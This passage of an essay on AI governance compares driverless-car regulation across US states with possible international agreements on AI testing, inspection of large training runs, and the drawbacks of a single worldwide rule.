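The record on driverless cars only partly supports his worry. Arizona used its loose rules to attract Uber, and by 2019 it still hadn't tightened them. But California kept requiring permits anyway, and Pennsylvania became stricter.

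### Rules that apply everywhere

If governments do value a lead more than the harm, each will keep loosening its rules unless they can agree to stop together. In the game above, an agreement returns each country's score from −4 to 0. But either could still gain a point by cheating, so the agreement is worth little without inspections. Abiri dismisses the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which both America and China signed, as a non-binding statement of principle.

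After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that the federal government require a safety plan from every company testing driverless cars and judge whether the plan was good enough. A company could still move from California to Arizona, but the same federal minimum would apply in both states. Countries with large markets could try something similar for AI by agreeing on common tests and banning the sale of models that fail them. The ban would apply to foreign developers who wanted to sell there. It wouldn't stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model, and it wouldn't address accidents inside a laboratory unless the agreement also covered tests before release.

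Inspectors could watch the largest training projects fairly easily, because those need so many chips and so much power, and only a few companies make the best chips. A test like OpenAI's in July is much harder to see from outside. An agreement might therefore work better for limits on training than for rules on running tests safely.

A worldwide rule also makes mistakes harder to discover. The National Academies could check whether genetically modified crops caused disease by comparing Americans, who had been eating them for twenty years, with Europeans, who mostly hadn't. If every country had joined Europe's halt in 1999, that comparison would have been impossible.
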